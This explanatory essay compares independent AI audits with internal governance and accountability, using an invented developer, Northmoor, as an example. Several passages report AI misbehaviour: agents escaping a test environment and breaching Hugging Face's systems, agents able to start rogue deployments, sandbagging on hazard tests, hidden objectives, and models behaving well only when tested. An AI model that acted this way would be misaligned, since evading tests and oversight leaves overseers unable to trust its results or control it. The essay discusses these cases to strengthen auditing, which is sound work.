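# How independent AI auditing relates to internal AI governance and accountability

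## What are an independent audit, internal governance and accountability?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide what to test, what to release and what to hold back. A company's internal governance is the set of roles, decision rights, policies and reporting lines it uses to make those decisions and answer for them. An independent audit is a systematic examination by someone outside the company, who compares what the company does with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

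Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders cannot judge these companies' safety claims from public information alone, because many of the details are confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. They want independent auditors with access to the non-public details to assess the claims. They also write that auditing complements internal safety practices rather than replaces them, which leaves open what each contributes.

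Miranda Bogen, who started an AI governance lab at a civil-society organisation, reviewed what she estimates were hundreds of assessment efforts with her team. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, she explains that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for dramatically different activities. She worries that lawmakers who are vague about what "audit" means could pass an audit requirement that looks like progress but accomplishes little.

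Northmoor, an invented company, illustrates these terms. It builds general-purpose models and often changes them by retraining them, adding safety filters or giving them new tools. Staff must complete hazard tests, which look for serious harm the changed model could cause, and the safety officer must sign off in writing before any model change goes live. Requests for exceptions go to a committee of the board. Northmoor approves about 2,000 changes a year, or roughly eight every working day.

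### The parties to an audit and its steps

The general form of an audit comes from accountancy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for auditors, and its framework for assurance work appears in the same handbook as its *A Framework for Audit Quality* (2021). The assurance framework involves an auditor (the "practitioner"), an auditee (the "responsible party") and the people who rely on the report (the "intended users"). An audit is meant to raise the users' confidence, and *The five elements*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, adds that at least one user must be someone other than the auditee.

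Without that outside user, the work looks much more like consulting. The IAASB describes consulting as work that is generally for the client's benefit only, with a scope agreed between the client and the consultant. A firm that spends a month inside Northmoor and gives the chief executive a private list of suggestions may do more good than an auditor would, but it gives a hospital that is thinking of buying the model nothing to rely on.

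Users also shape the audit before it starts. ICAEW notes that the auditor may not be able to tell whether the criteria are suitable without a reasonably definable group of users. The hospital wants to know whether the model gets drug doses wrong, while an insurer wants to know how often Northmoor waives its own release rule, so no single set of criteria will serve both well.

Someone must also request the audit. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls this role the "audit client" and lists regulators, contracting parties and customers among those who request outside audits. A company can also hire its own auditor. The two then have a commercial relationship that excludes the report's users, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

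The work itself runs through four steps.

1. **Agree the criteria.** These are the requirements with which the auditor will compare the evidence. They can come from a law, a published standard or the company's own policy.
2. **Gather evidence.** ISO counts records, statements of fact and other information as audit evidence, provided that it bears on the criteria and somebody can verify it.
3. **Conclude.** The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria, which yields findings, and then weighs all the findings together to reach a conclusion.
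4. **Report.** The auditor puts the conclusion in writing for the users.

The first step affects the outcome more than it may seem to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards, including informal best practice, as well as checking the developer's own claims. Otherwise, a developer could claim only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", and an auditor could confirm this in full without anybody learning much. IAASB adds that, before accepting the job, a practitioner should check that the intended users will be able to see the criteria and should expect to be able to get the evidence. If Northmoor will not let an auditor read its sign-off records, the auditor should not give a conclusion about sign-offs.

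For the second step, an auditor at Northmoor would be unlikely to read all 2,000 change files. Auditors have limited time and money, so they generally work from samples, and ISO says the confidence a conclusion deserves depends on how well they sampled. The auditor might pull a few hundred files, check each for test results and a dated signature, and then interview the safety officer. Brundage and colleagues list many other possible sources, including board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads, and walkthroughs in which the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish.

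Findings and conclusions are easy to confuse. "Change 412 went live a day before the safety officer signed" is a finding. "Northmoor followed its release rule last year, apart from a small number of late signatures" is a conclusion because it requires judging how many late signatures are too many.

An auditor can reach a conclusion in two ways. In what IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the company, does the measuring, and the auditor checks whether the resulting statement is free of material error. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. For example, an auditor could check Northmoor's published statement that it tested every change, or could count how many of the changes Northmoor tested. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing covers both, since it includes verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices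 against standards.

The proposed audit report would cover the scope, the conclusion and the reasoning behind it, the conditions under which the conclusion holds, how much confidence it deserves, and recommendations for fixing what the auditor found. The board and executives might get the full text, while outsiders, who may need the report most, might get only a redacted version.

### Evaluation, verification and certification

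Several activities resemble an audit or form part of one. The definitions of evaluation and verification below follow Brundage and colleagues, who use "assessment" to mean either or both.

| Term | What someone does | At Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures or analyses a property of a model, a system or an organisation | Staff record how often a changed model helps with a simulated cyberattack |
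| Verification | Confirms whether one specific claim is true | A checker confirms that the safety officer signed change 412 before it went live |
| Audit | Gathers evidence, judges it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion | An outside firm samples the year's changes and reports whether the company kept to its release rule |
| Certification | Issues, as an independent third party, a statement that something meets specified requirements | A certification body attests that the company's risk management meets a published standard |

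An evaluation doesn't need a pass mark. A hazard test can show that a model completes 30% of some dangerous task, but someone has to supply a criterion for judging whether 30% is acceptable. The distinction between evaluation and audit is less clear when the testers are external. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats the testing organisation METR as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned it to evaluate their models, but notes that METR regards itself as a research organisation. METR's view is more accurate, because testing what a model can do without an agreed requirement to judge it against is evaluation, even if the tester is independent.

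Certification gives the reader less information than an audit, because a certificate mostly just states that requirements were met, without the reasons, exceptions and doubts that an auditor's report can contain. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry that draws on the ISO vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines certification as third-party attestation. The companion entry, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements. It adds that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

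Users want assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true or that a control works. They get it from someone who has examined the evidence. Assurance comes in degrees. Accountants distinguish "reasonable" from "limited" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI.

The word "audit" conveys little unless the criteria are specified. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor measures a specific bias metric. In Bogen's view, this works very well for comparing organisations but poorly for discovering forms of discrimination that nobody has thought to measure. A company's own staff, testing an unreleased model without a fixed list of harms, have the opposite strengths. They have little independence, but they can look for any kind of harm, and early enough to change the product.

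### Whose auditor?

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor acts for someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. Independent auditing organisations, certification bodies and government regulators carry out third-party audits.

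An outside auditor is therefore not always a third-party auditor. If Northmoor hires a contractor to run its own yearly self-check, that is still a first-party audit. If a bank that uses Northmoor's model sends two of its risk staff to inspect the sign-off records, that is a second-party audit. The bank's staff have good reason to be strict, but they are protecting the bank's interests, so they may pay little attention to a problem that affects only Northmoor's other customers.

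The term "internal audit" is more confusing because it has two meanings, which people in AI regularly mix up. Schuett distinguishes a loose sense from a technical one. In the loose sense, it is any audit that members of the organisation carry out themselves, whether of a model, a product or a management process. In corporate governance, it is a specific function, usually a team, that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. This team is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, typically to its audit committee.

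The difference is easy to see at Northmoor. Suppose three engineers on the model team check a new safety filter against company policy and send the results to the head of product. They have done an internal audit in the loose sense. They are not an internal audit function, because the person who receives their findings is the person who wants to ship the filter. (Some researchers draw the line in a third place. Schuett mentions a scheme that goes by whether auditor and company have a contract, under which METR would count as an internal auditor.)

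A board would want such a team because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In the arrangement Schuett describes, the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports on how far the board can trust the chief risk officer's methods. Internal audit is the third line in the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing up risk work inside a company.

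Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that external stakeholders and the public do not see internal audits as credible and independent, because organisations run them in different ways and rarely share the results externally. Even a flawless internal audit can therefore do little for outsiders if they never see its results.

### The parts of internal governance

Internal governance is mostly about who decides, who checks, who can stop a release and who is told. At Northmoor, a product team proposes a change, and staff run the hazard tests. The safety officer decides whether the change may go live and can stop it by not signing. The board committee decides on exceptions.

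Northmoor's rule is weakest on the last of the four questions, who is told. The committee hears about a change only when someone asks it for an exception. The rule gives no one the job of reporting on the other approvals, so a director could sit on the committee for years without learning that the safety officer signs most forms in under a minute.

This arrangement includes internal controls, which are specific procedures meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. The written sign-off is a preventive control. A weekly comparison of what is live with what the safety officer has signed would be a detective control, and a procedure for rolling back unapproved changes would be a corrective one. Governance also determines who may write, waive or change these controls.

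It also determines how well a control works. Two versions of Northmoor could use the same sign-off form but have different reporting lines. In one, the safety officer answers to the chief executive and can contact the board committee directly. In the other, the safety officer answers to the head of product, whose bonus depends on launch dates. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of pressure at AI developers, where safety teams can be pushed to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An auditor who looked only at the forms would see no difference between the two companies.

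### Accountability, and where an audit report fits in

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition fits a company just as well. He wanted something that a researcher could check for, whereas people often use "accountability" loosely to praise an organisation as open and well run.

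Northmoor could publish its release rule and all its test results and still not be accountable in Bovens's sense. Transparency gives a forum material to examine, but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. The sign-off rule is control rather than accountability. Bovens treats control as the broader category, which includes orders, incentives and laws that steer conduct without anyone having to justify it afterwards. Accountability concerns past conduct, but it also affects what people do beforehand because they anticipate it. A safety officer who expects the board committee to go through last month's approvals will probably read the next test report more carefully.

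Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens agrees with those who say that sanctions must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen in many countries, get results without any formal power to punish. A damaged reputation can count as a consequence.

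He also names two difficulties. The first, "many eyes", is that an organisation answers to several forums, each with its own criteria, so Northmoor might satisfy its regulator but not its customers. The second, "many hands", is that so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. A written sign-off partly solves the second problem by attaching one name to each change.

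Suppose that an independent auditor samples 200 of Northmoor's changes and finds ten that went live with no signature. The report provides reliable information about the company's conduct and an expert judgement of it, both of which accountability needs. However good the audit is, what happens next depends on who receives the report. The board can summon the safety officer, ask about the ten changes and replace the people responsible. A regulator with the legal power to do so can demand an explanation and fine the company. A customer can cancel its contract. If the report goes only to the executive who ordered it, that executive can ignore it.

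The auditor is partly a forum too. Auditors question staff and pass judgement, and Bovens lists them among the administrative forums to which public bodies answer, but they usually lack the power to enforce. Ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but parliament puts pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency. Bovens also gives voluntary audits as an example of an obligation that an actor imposes on itself. A company that chooses to be audited can decline the next year, unless a law, a contract or its own board holds it to the commitment.

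Brundage and colleagues divide the work similarly. They say safety requires standards for what is sufficient, incentives for companies to follow those standards, and evidence for everyone else that they do. An audit provides the evidence. It can also strengthen the incentives, for instance when an insurer charges less to a company that passes, but only because the insurer acts on the auditor's findings.

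## What does a favourable audit establish, and what does it leave open?

An insurer that lowers Northmoor's premium after a favourable audit may be relying on a single sentence: "In our opinion, during 2026 Northmoor complied in all material respects with its release rule for the models it sells." The sentence specifies what was audited (the release of models that Northmoor sells), the criteria (the release rule) and the period (2026). The rest of the audit report should give the evidence and the assurance level, which is how much confidence the auditor claims. Readers who skip any of these five parts can easily take the sentence to mean more than it does.

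An audit often covers less than readers assume. Northmoor's engineers also use models that the company doesn't sell, and the auditor's sentence does not cover them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a conclusion about one part of a company as a conclusion about the whole. The auditor's sentence could be true even if the company controls its flagship product tightly but gives an internal tool much broader permissions, or guards its public interface well but stores its model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, somewhere less secure. It could also be true if a model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but does harm once engineers connect it to other software and let it work on its own for hours.

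An agreed scope can also exclude what readers most want to know. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. Redwood Research explains that the agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went or whether the planned fixes would be effective. METR (2026) adds that confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was also out of scope, although someone who saw both reports could easily assume the investigation had done so.

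Criteria have to be precise enough for a company to fail them. Northmoor's rule requires "hazard tests" before release, but it is unclear whether a test that crashed halfway counts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A reviewer can apply the text as written, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into a set of processes and grade how mature each is. The first, minimalist option leaves the reviewer to decide case by case what a vague sentence requires, so two reviewers could read the same files and disagree.

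The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. In the minimalist review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer looks only at material such as public documents and organisation charts, which shows how a company intends to run itself. Finding out whether it does so takes interviews, logs and technical records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes whether a control is well designed from whether it works in practice. Northmoor's sign-off would pass a review of its design alone even if the safety officer signed most forms in under a minute.

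METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states carefully what was assessed, when, with what access, and what METR concluded. It is an evaluation rather than an audit, since nobody set a pass mark. From 16 February to 16 March, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR also disclosed that any participant could have left silently partway through, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out.

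### Following the wrong rule

An auditor can correctly report that Northmoor complied fully with its own rule even though its model is dangerous. Suppose the rule lets the safety officer sign off on a changed model if it completes fewer than 60 of the 100 tasks in a simulated cyberattack. Nobody at Northmoor has realised that a model that completes 40 can already help an unskilled attacker shut down a hospital's network. The current model completes 52. Staff tested all 2,000 of the year's changes, no result reached 60, and the safety officer signed every form on time.

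An auditor who read all 2,000 files instead of 200 would be surer that Northmoor followed its rule, but would learn nothing about where the threshold ought to be. An insurer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the threshold is adequate should be at most 70% confident that Northmoor both has an adequate rule and followed it, even after a perfect compliance audit.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. They argue for compliance reviews but warn that an inaccurate one could create a false sense of security. At Northmoor, an accurate compliance review also creates a false sense of security.

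The difference matters most when the company sets its own criteria, because it can then change what counts as passing. Managers who expect a compliance audit have a reason to write promises that are easy to keep. The criteria can also depend on what other companies do. Homewood and colleagues cite Meta and OpenAI as companies that, in 2025, defined acceptable risk relative to competitors' deployments. Under such a framework, a company could accept more risk after a rival's launch and remain fully compliant.

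A failed compliance audit is ambiguous too. If Northmoor had set its threshold at 5 tasks and released a model that completed 7, it would have broken its rule without putting anybody in much danger. It would still have been useful for customers to learn that Northmoor doesn't always keep its promises.

Outside reviewers can judge directly whether a developer's argument is adequate. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, using some non-public material, and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so it could have reached this view even if the risk was in fact very low. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures would not have reached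 it.

Adequacy is harder to audit than compliance because the auditor needs a defensible view of where the threshold belongs. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of audit criteria for frontier AI is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. They also call for measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until such criteria exist, conclusions about adequacy will depend heavily on who the auditor is. A company that pays only for a compliance audit can partly compensate by publishing its threshold and test results, so that outside specialists can debate whether a threshold of 60 is too high.

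### Models, surrounding systems and governance

An auditor at Northmoor could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way people make decisions about it. Gomez and colleagues compare these options for internal audit functions, rating them by judgement rather than measurement. An outside auditor would probably find it harder to get access, but the ranking of the options should be much the same.

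| What the auditor examines | A question at Northmoor | How fast the conclusion goes stale | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the hazard tests show what the model can really do? | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Would monitoring catch a customer who used the model for an attack? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety officer stop a launch that the head of product wants? | Slowly | Low | Low |
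| All three together | Do release decisions reflect what the tests and the monitoring show? | Slowly | Highest | Medium |

Conclusions about models become outdated fastest because developers keep changing the models and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Auditing models also requires scarce specialists and can delay a launch. Auditing governance relies mostly on interviews and documents, and its conclusions last longer because companies seldom change who has authority over which decisions.

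That durability is less useful than it seems, because a statement such as "The board committee can veto any release" may stay true for years while the company's models go from harmless to dangerous. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited in a 2017 data breach. Model tests, by contrast, can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether a thief could copy its weights or whether the board would act on a bad result.

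A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, belongs mostly in the governance row. To earn one, a company must convince a certification body that it has policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for improving all of them. The company sets its own criteria for accepting risks. Since the standard contains no maximum score on a cyberattack test, Northmoor could hold a valid certificate with its threshold at 60.

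A test of dangerous capabilities gives almost the opposite information. If testers report that a model completed 52 of the 100 tasks, a hospital learns a lot about that version but nothing about whether Northmoor will test the next one. A customer buying this month's model needs the test more, while one signing a five-year contract needs both.

Other certificates have similar limits. Developers often publish ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, which are accountants' reports on a company's security controls. Gomez and colleagues accept that these documents strengthen confidence in particular technical claims. In December 2025, however, they found little evidence that any developer's assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks.

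### How much confidence the auditor claims

Two auditors can assess the same thing against the same criteria but claim different levels of confidence. To give what accountants call reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence for a positive opinion, such as "Northmoor complied." For limited assurance, the auditor does less or sees less, and normally states the conclusion in the negative, such as "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that Northmoor did not comply." The strength of this second conclusion depends on how far the auditor looked, which a hurried reader may miss. Even with reasonable assurance, there is some risk that the auditor is wrong.

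Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. The dates and costs below are their January 2026 estimates. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume significant investment.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
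| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; logs, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
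| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend that every frontier developer start with at least AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-4 is for cases where an audit must catch even determined cheating, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an AI safety agreement.

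An assurance level describes the audit, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. The four levels differ in scope as well as confidence, whereas the accountants' two levels differ only in confidence. An AAL-1 conclusion is mainly about one system, while at AAL-3 every activity of the company is in scope unless someone has agreed otherwise, so "audited at AAL-2" means little until the reader knows what the auditor examined. METR's work with the four companies does not fit neatly on the scale because it covered internal use across whole companies, which is broader than AAL-1, but only for a single month.

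The information an auditor takes on trust probably matters most to an outsider. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes, sloppiness and gaps between policy and practice, but they are less likely to find deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues thought only these two levels would be feasible during 2026. If they were right, this year's favourable conclusions hold only where the company was honest with its auditor.

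### What deeper access adds

An auditor with "black-box" access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot look inside it. Researchers have disagreed about whether this is enough, as Goyal and colleagues recount. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is not enough for rigorous audits. Researchers have also planted hidden behaviours in models and asked teams to find them, and the results support that view. In one exercise, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. *AuditBench* (2026) describes another in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on tests. If Northmoor's model did this, it might complete only 20 tasks in the hazard test instead of 52, and the safety officer would sign in good faith.

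Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps an auditor, compared with more data (more queries) and more computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and varied what it had access to.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

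In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by how often it ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access only to outputs, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

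The test's design nearly guaranteed the score of 0.50, because no one can tell from a bare yes or no which input produced it. The models were also tiny classifiers that the researchers had trained for the test. But real auditors face a similar problem, since the answers they get through a company's interface may not come from the model its customers use. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check for this by comparing the statistical signatures of the model behind the interface and the one customers use.

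The lie-detection task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data only partly made up for a lack of access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. However, with full access and the most data, probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained to detect averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. So an auditor with full access who reports that a lie detector found nothing has shown little about kinds of lies the detector wasn't trained on. Better detectors may exist, since the researchers describe their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

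The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim being checked. An auditor checking whether Northmoor's model favours one group of patients can do this well by querying the model many times. An auditor who suspects that Northmoor is swapping in a safer model for the audit needs internal access.

Access to the model, however extensive, is not enough to establish claims about governance. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could meet the standard at Northmoor without speaking to the safety officer, and would then have little basis for saying whether the officer reads the test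 results before signing.

An audit result should make it obvious when the assessor did not have enough access. Under the rating scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), if the assessor cannot rate even one subcategory for lack of access, the whole system gets the lowest of four ratings, below the one for failing to meet baseline industry expectations. This may be harsh on a company with a good legal reason for withholding one document, but it removes the temptation to hide a bad result by refusing access.

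### When a conclusion should expire

The statement that Northmoor followed its release rule in 2026 will still be true in 2040, but by then it will no longer give readers a reason to think that Northmoor follows the rule.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, they want the conclusion to be suspended automatically until someone reviews it. They admit that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

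A sensible approach for Northmoor would be to withdraw only the conclusions that a change affects. Retraining the model should void conclusions about what it can do. Adding a tool or weakening a safety filter should void them too, even if the weights stay the same. Those changes should also reopen the question of whether monitoring works. If Northmoor moved the safety officer under the head of product, the test results would stand but the conclusion about governance would not. Correcting a spelling mistake in the interface should not void any conclusions.

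Northmoor makes 2,000 small changes a year. If one change in 500 is material, independently of the others, the chance of no material change in the quarter after an audit (500 changes) is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 37%. Over a full year, it is under 2%. An annual audit of Northmoor's models would therefore be out of date for much of the year, and the customer would not know when that happened unless someone were watching the changes.

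Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly audits for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after events such as a release or an incident, and continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Gomez and colleagues report that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days, so about three would fall between annual audits. In its report on the four companies, METR warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026, so people had to rely on the first exercise's conclusion for about five months before the next period began.

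An audit's conclusion can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing. Gomez and colleagues point to Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models. In August 2025, the company described cyberattacks that humans still closely directed. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Even if a developer had frozen its model that August, an auditor's conclusion about how attackers were likely to use it would have needed review three months later.

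## What does internal governance do that an audit cannot?

Suppose three months after a favourable audit, Northmoor's safety staff discover that the release rule's threshold of 60 cyberattack tasks is far too high, and that the model on sale, which completes 52, is dangerous. Somebody has to lower the threshold, warn customers, search the logs for attackers who have already used the model, fix the safety filters, and decide whether to withdraw the model. An auditor could later judge how well Northmoor did this, but couldn't do it, because the work requires authority over staff, money and releases. Most of it also can't wait for the next audit.

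If Northmoor gave its auditor a veto over releases, the auditor would have to judge their own decisions in the next year's audit, and a hospital or an insurer would have much less reason to rely on the conclusion. Reviewing 2,000 changes a year at one hour each would also take 2,000 hours, which is more than a full-time job. The reviewer would have to be available every working day and would in effect be doing a safety officer's job from outside the company.

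### The Three Lines Model at an AI developer

As companies grow, they divide risk work among legal, security, compliance and other teams. These teams can duplicate each other's work, or each can assume that another team is covering a given risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, publishes the Three Lines Model to help companies avoid both problems. Schuett reports that most listed companies have adopted it and that it is especially popular in finance.

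The first line consists of the people who build and run the product. At a frontier developer, these are the researchers who train models, the engineers who deploy them and the managers who decide what to sell. They are ultimately responsible for managing risk because their choices create it. A Northmoor engineer who gives a model a new tool must run the hazard tests and report any that crash halfway, rather than leave them for the safety officer to find.

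Specialists in safety, security and compliance make up the second line. They help the product teams but also monitor and challenge them. Northmoor's safety officer belongs to this line, and part of the job is to ask whether a score of 52 is as reassuring as the head of product thinks. But the officer also approves releases, and anyone who has signed 2,000 forms has a reason to believe the forms were fine. Northmoor could leave the release decision with the head of product and give the officer only a veto, or it could keep the present arrangement and have somebody else check the sign-offs.

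The third line, internal audit, checks the first two. Its staff don't build models or approve releases, and they report to the board, which decides how much risk the company will accept and can replace the executives. Outside auditors and regulators are outside all three lines.

If a hazard test returns a score of 63 against a limit of 60, the engineer holds the change back and reports the score. The safety officer refuses to sign and checks whether related models have the same problem. If the head of product wants an exception, the board committee decides. Internal audit gets involved only some months later, when its staff pull the record, look for other scores above 60, and find out whether those changes also went to the committee or whether somebody quietly reran the test until it passed.

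The division of work is less clear in practice at AI developers. Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training, and that they have strong incentives to ship quickly and may play down a worrying result without realising it. The same people can therefore end up doing the work of two of the three lines, even when the organisation chart keeps those lines separate.

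### What the board doesn't hear

Northmoor's chief executive could truthfully tell the board that every change passed its hazard tests. The directors could not easily find out that the tests omitted a dangerous capability. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives (the agents) know far more about it and choose what to tell the board.

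An internal audit function is meant to close this gap. Schuett lists four reasons why a developer's evaluations could mislead its board, and suggests how an internal auditor could address each.

- The company may never have tested for some capability. Auditors can examine how staff choose their tests and ask industry bodies what other developers test for.
- Results in a laboratory may say little about the real world. Auditors can try to predict later results from earlier ones, which shows decision-makers how far to trust them.
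- The testers may want the model to pass. Auditors can sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations.
- The model may behave well only because it is under test. Auditors with enough technical skill can check for deception themselves.

Schuett also wants internal auditors to check whether the company follows its safety framework. A pause would cost a developer so much that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude its safeguards are adequate. Auditors could not detect this pressure by reading the final sign-off, so he suggests they also attend meetings and interview staff.

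Schuett cites OpenAI's board in November 2023 as an example of one that lacked good information. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them. After criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome, since many details are not public, but it might have given the directors evidence beyond their own word against Altman's.

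Employees may also know things they are afraid to tell their managers. Suppose a Northmoor engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead threatens to fire anyone who delays the launch. Telling a journalist could expose dangerous technical details, and telling the research lead would be pointless. Schuett proposes that whistleblowers be able to go to the internal audit team. Because the team is independent of management but still inside the company, the engineer could discuss confidential matters freely. The auditors could then take the case to the board and advise the engineer on whistleblower protection. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

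Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal audit works. Schuett reviews studies that associate it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good internal auditors. The studies also concern ordinary companies, whose auditors know fairly well what a working control looks like, whereas Schuett notes that no internal audit methodology exists yet for frontier AI.

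### How to set up an internal audit function

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, published in 2020 by Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, is the best-known early proposal for auditing inside AI companies. It sets out a five-stage "end-to-end" audit of a single AI system while the company is still developing it.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, which of the company's ethical principles apply and whom the system might harm.
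2. **Mapping.** They work out who is building the system and who has a stake in it, and interview the people involved.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** They gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended uses and limits.
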